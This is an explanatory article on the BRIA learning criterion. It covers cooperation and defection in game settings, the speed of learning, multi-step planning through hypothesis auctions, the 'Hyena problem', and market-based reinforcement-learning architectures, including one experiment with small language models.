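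Unlike cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this cooperation doesn't depend on fear of retaliation, because neither agent cares about later rounds. Learners that minimise regret always end up defecting. But the two agents in the proof coordinate their tests, which real opponents would have no obvious reason to do. The theorem also allows unattractive outcomes, such as the lopsided arrangement in which Alice gets 2.4 and Bob gets 1.2. In matching pennies, either fixed move might lose every time, so the guaranteed amount is only the payoff for losing. The theorem therefore permits a pair of BRIAs in which one wins 99% of the rounds, although the other could win half of them by tossing a coin that its opponent can't predict.

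It is unclear whether agents that simply run the auction will learn to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld told AXRP that two exact copies would learn to cooperate. Whenever a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins in one copy, it also wins in the other, so it never gets the payoff of 3 for defecting while the other agent cooperates. If the agents differ, a hypothesis might find a way to defect in rounds when the other agent cooperates, for instance by using the colour of one pixel in its observations, and this would push play towards a Nash equilibrium. In his own experiments the agents generally learned to defect, but the hypotheses were simple and weren't designed to coordinate across agents. Different versions of the paper prove different results, some leading to Nash equilibrium and some to cooperation, and in 2023 he was still unsure which conclusion was right.

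### How long the long run is

Like the logical induction criterion, the BRIA criterion permits any finite number of mistakes. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this because it lets them write down an agent that meets the criterion, whereas a bounded-optimal program is usually hard to write down.

According to Oesterheld, the speed of learning depends mainly on how soon the right hypothesis starts to receive money and how much money goes to bad ones. Smaller allowances give bad hypotheses less money, but they can also delay the right one. If we cut the allowances in the auction above to a tenth, each wait between the risky hypothesis's later wins would be about 5 × 10²¹ times as long as the one before, instead of 148 times. A good hypothesis that lost its wealth through early bad luck would also have to wait just as long for another chance.

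The agent's choices also never fully converge. If it had to name a fair price for a bet on a coin toss every day, it would learn to answer one half on nearly all days but would keep giving every other answer from time to time. Logical induction ensures coherence in the limit, and it is an open question whether a stricter version of the BRIA criterion could do the same.

### Plans that take more than one step

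The criterion favours taking a blue box even if doing so brings a high reward today and low rewards for the next thousand rounds. If the problem divides into separate episodes, the agent can treat a complete plan for each episode as a single option. Otherwise, Oesterheld suggests paying the winner of each auction a share of later rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. He hasn't worked out the details, and he notes that a hypothesis with a good plan for the next hundred steps may lose control at step 50 to a bad one with money to spend, so it can't safely promise what the plan is worth.

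"The Hyena problem in long-term planning" shows that letting hypotheses buy a whole series of actions at once also causes problems. If owners never have to sell, a hypothesis that gets rich early can hold on to long series of future actions and use the income to keep others out. If owners must sell to anyone who bids more than they paid, others can take the profits and leave the owners with the losses.

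For example, suppose an action pays 15 or 5, depending on a coin toss the next day. Its expected value is 10, so a sensible bidder pays 10 for it. If the coin lands heads, another bidder (the hyena) buys it for slightly over 10 and collects 15. If it lands tails, nobody else wants it, and the owner gets 5. The owner therefore receives about 7.5 on average, so a worse action that reliably pays 8 will win the auction. The owner could make its original bid depend on the coin, but it would then have to keep track of every such detail instead of just the expected value.

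Competition might help. If several bidders can see the coin, they should bid the price after heads up to nearly 15, which gives the first owner its full 10 on average. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes an auction that relies on such competition. Each winner pays its bid to the previous winner and keeps whatever reward its action brings, plus the next winner's bid. The idea goes back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's Hayek machine, a learning program. At equilibrium, each bid equals the expected value of the rewards that follow. But nothing yet guarantees that the bidders, which are just programs, reach equilibrium, or that the agent as a whole satisfies anything like the BRIA criterion over many steps.

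Such auctions can work in practice without a guarantee. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) ran one among small language models with specialised roles. Their accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run and to 43.9% on average. The same model working alone scored 51.9%.
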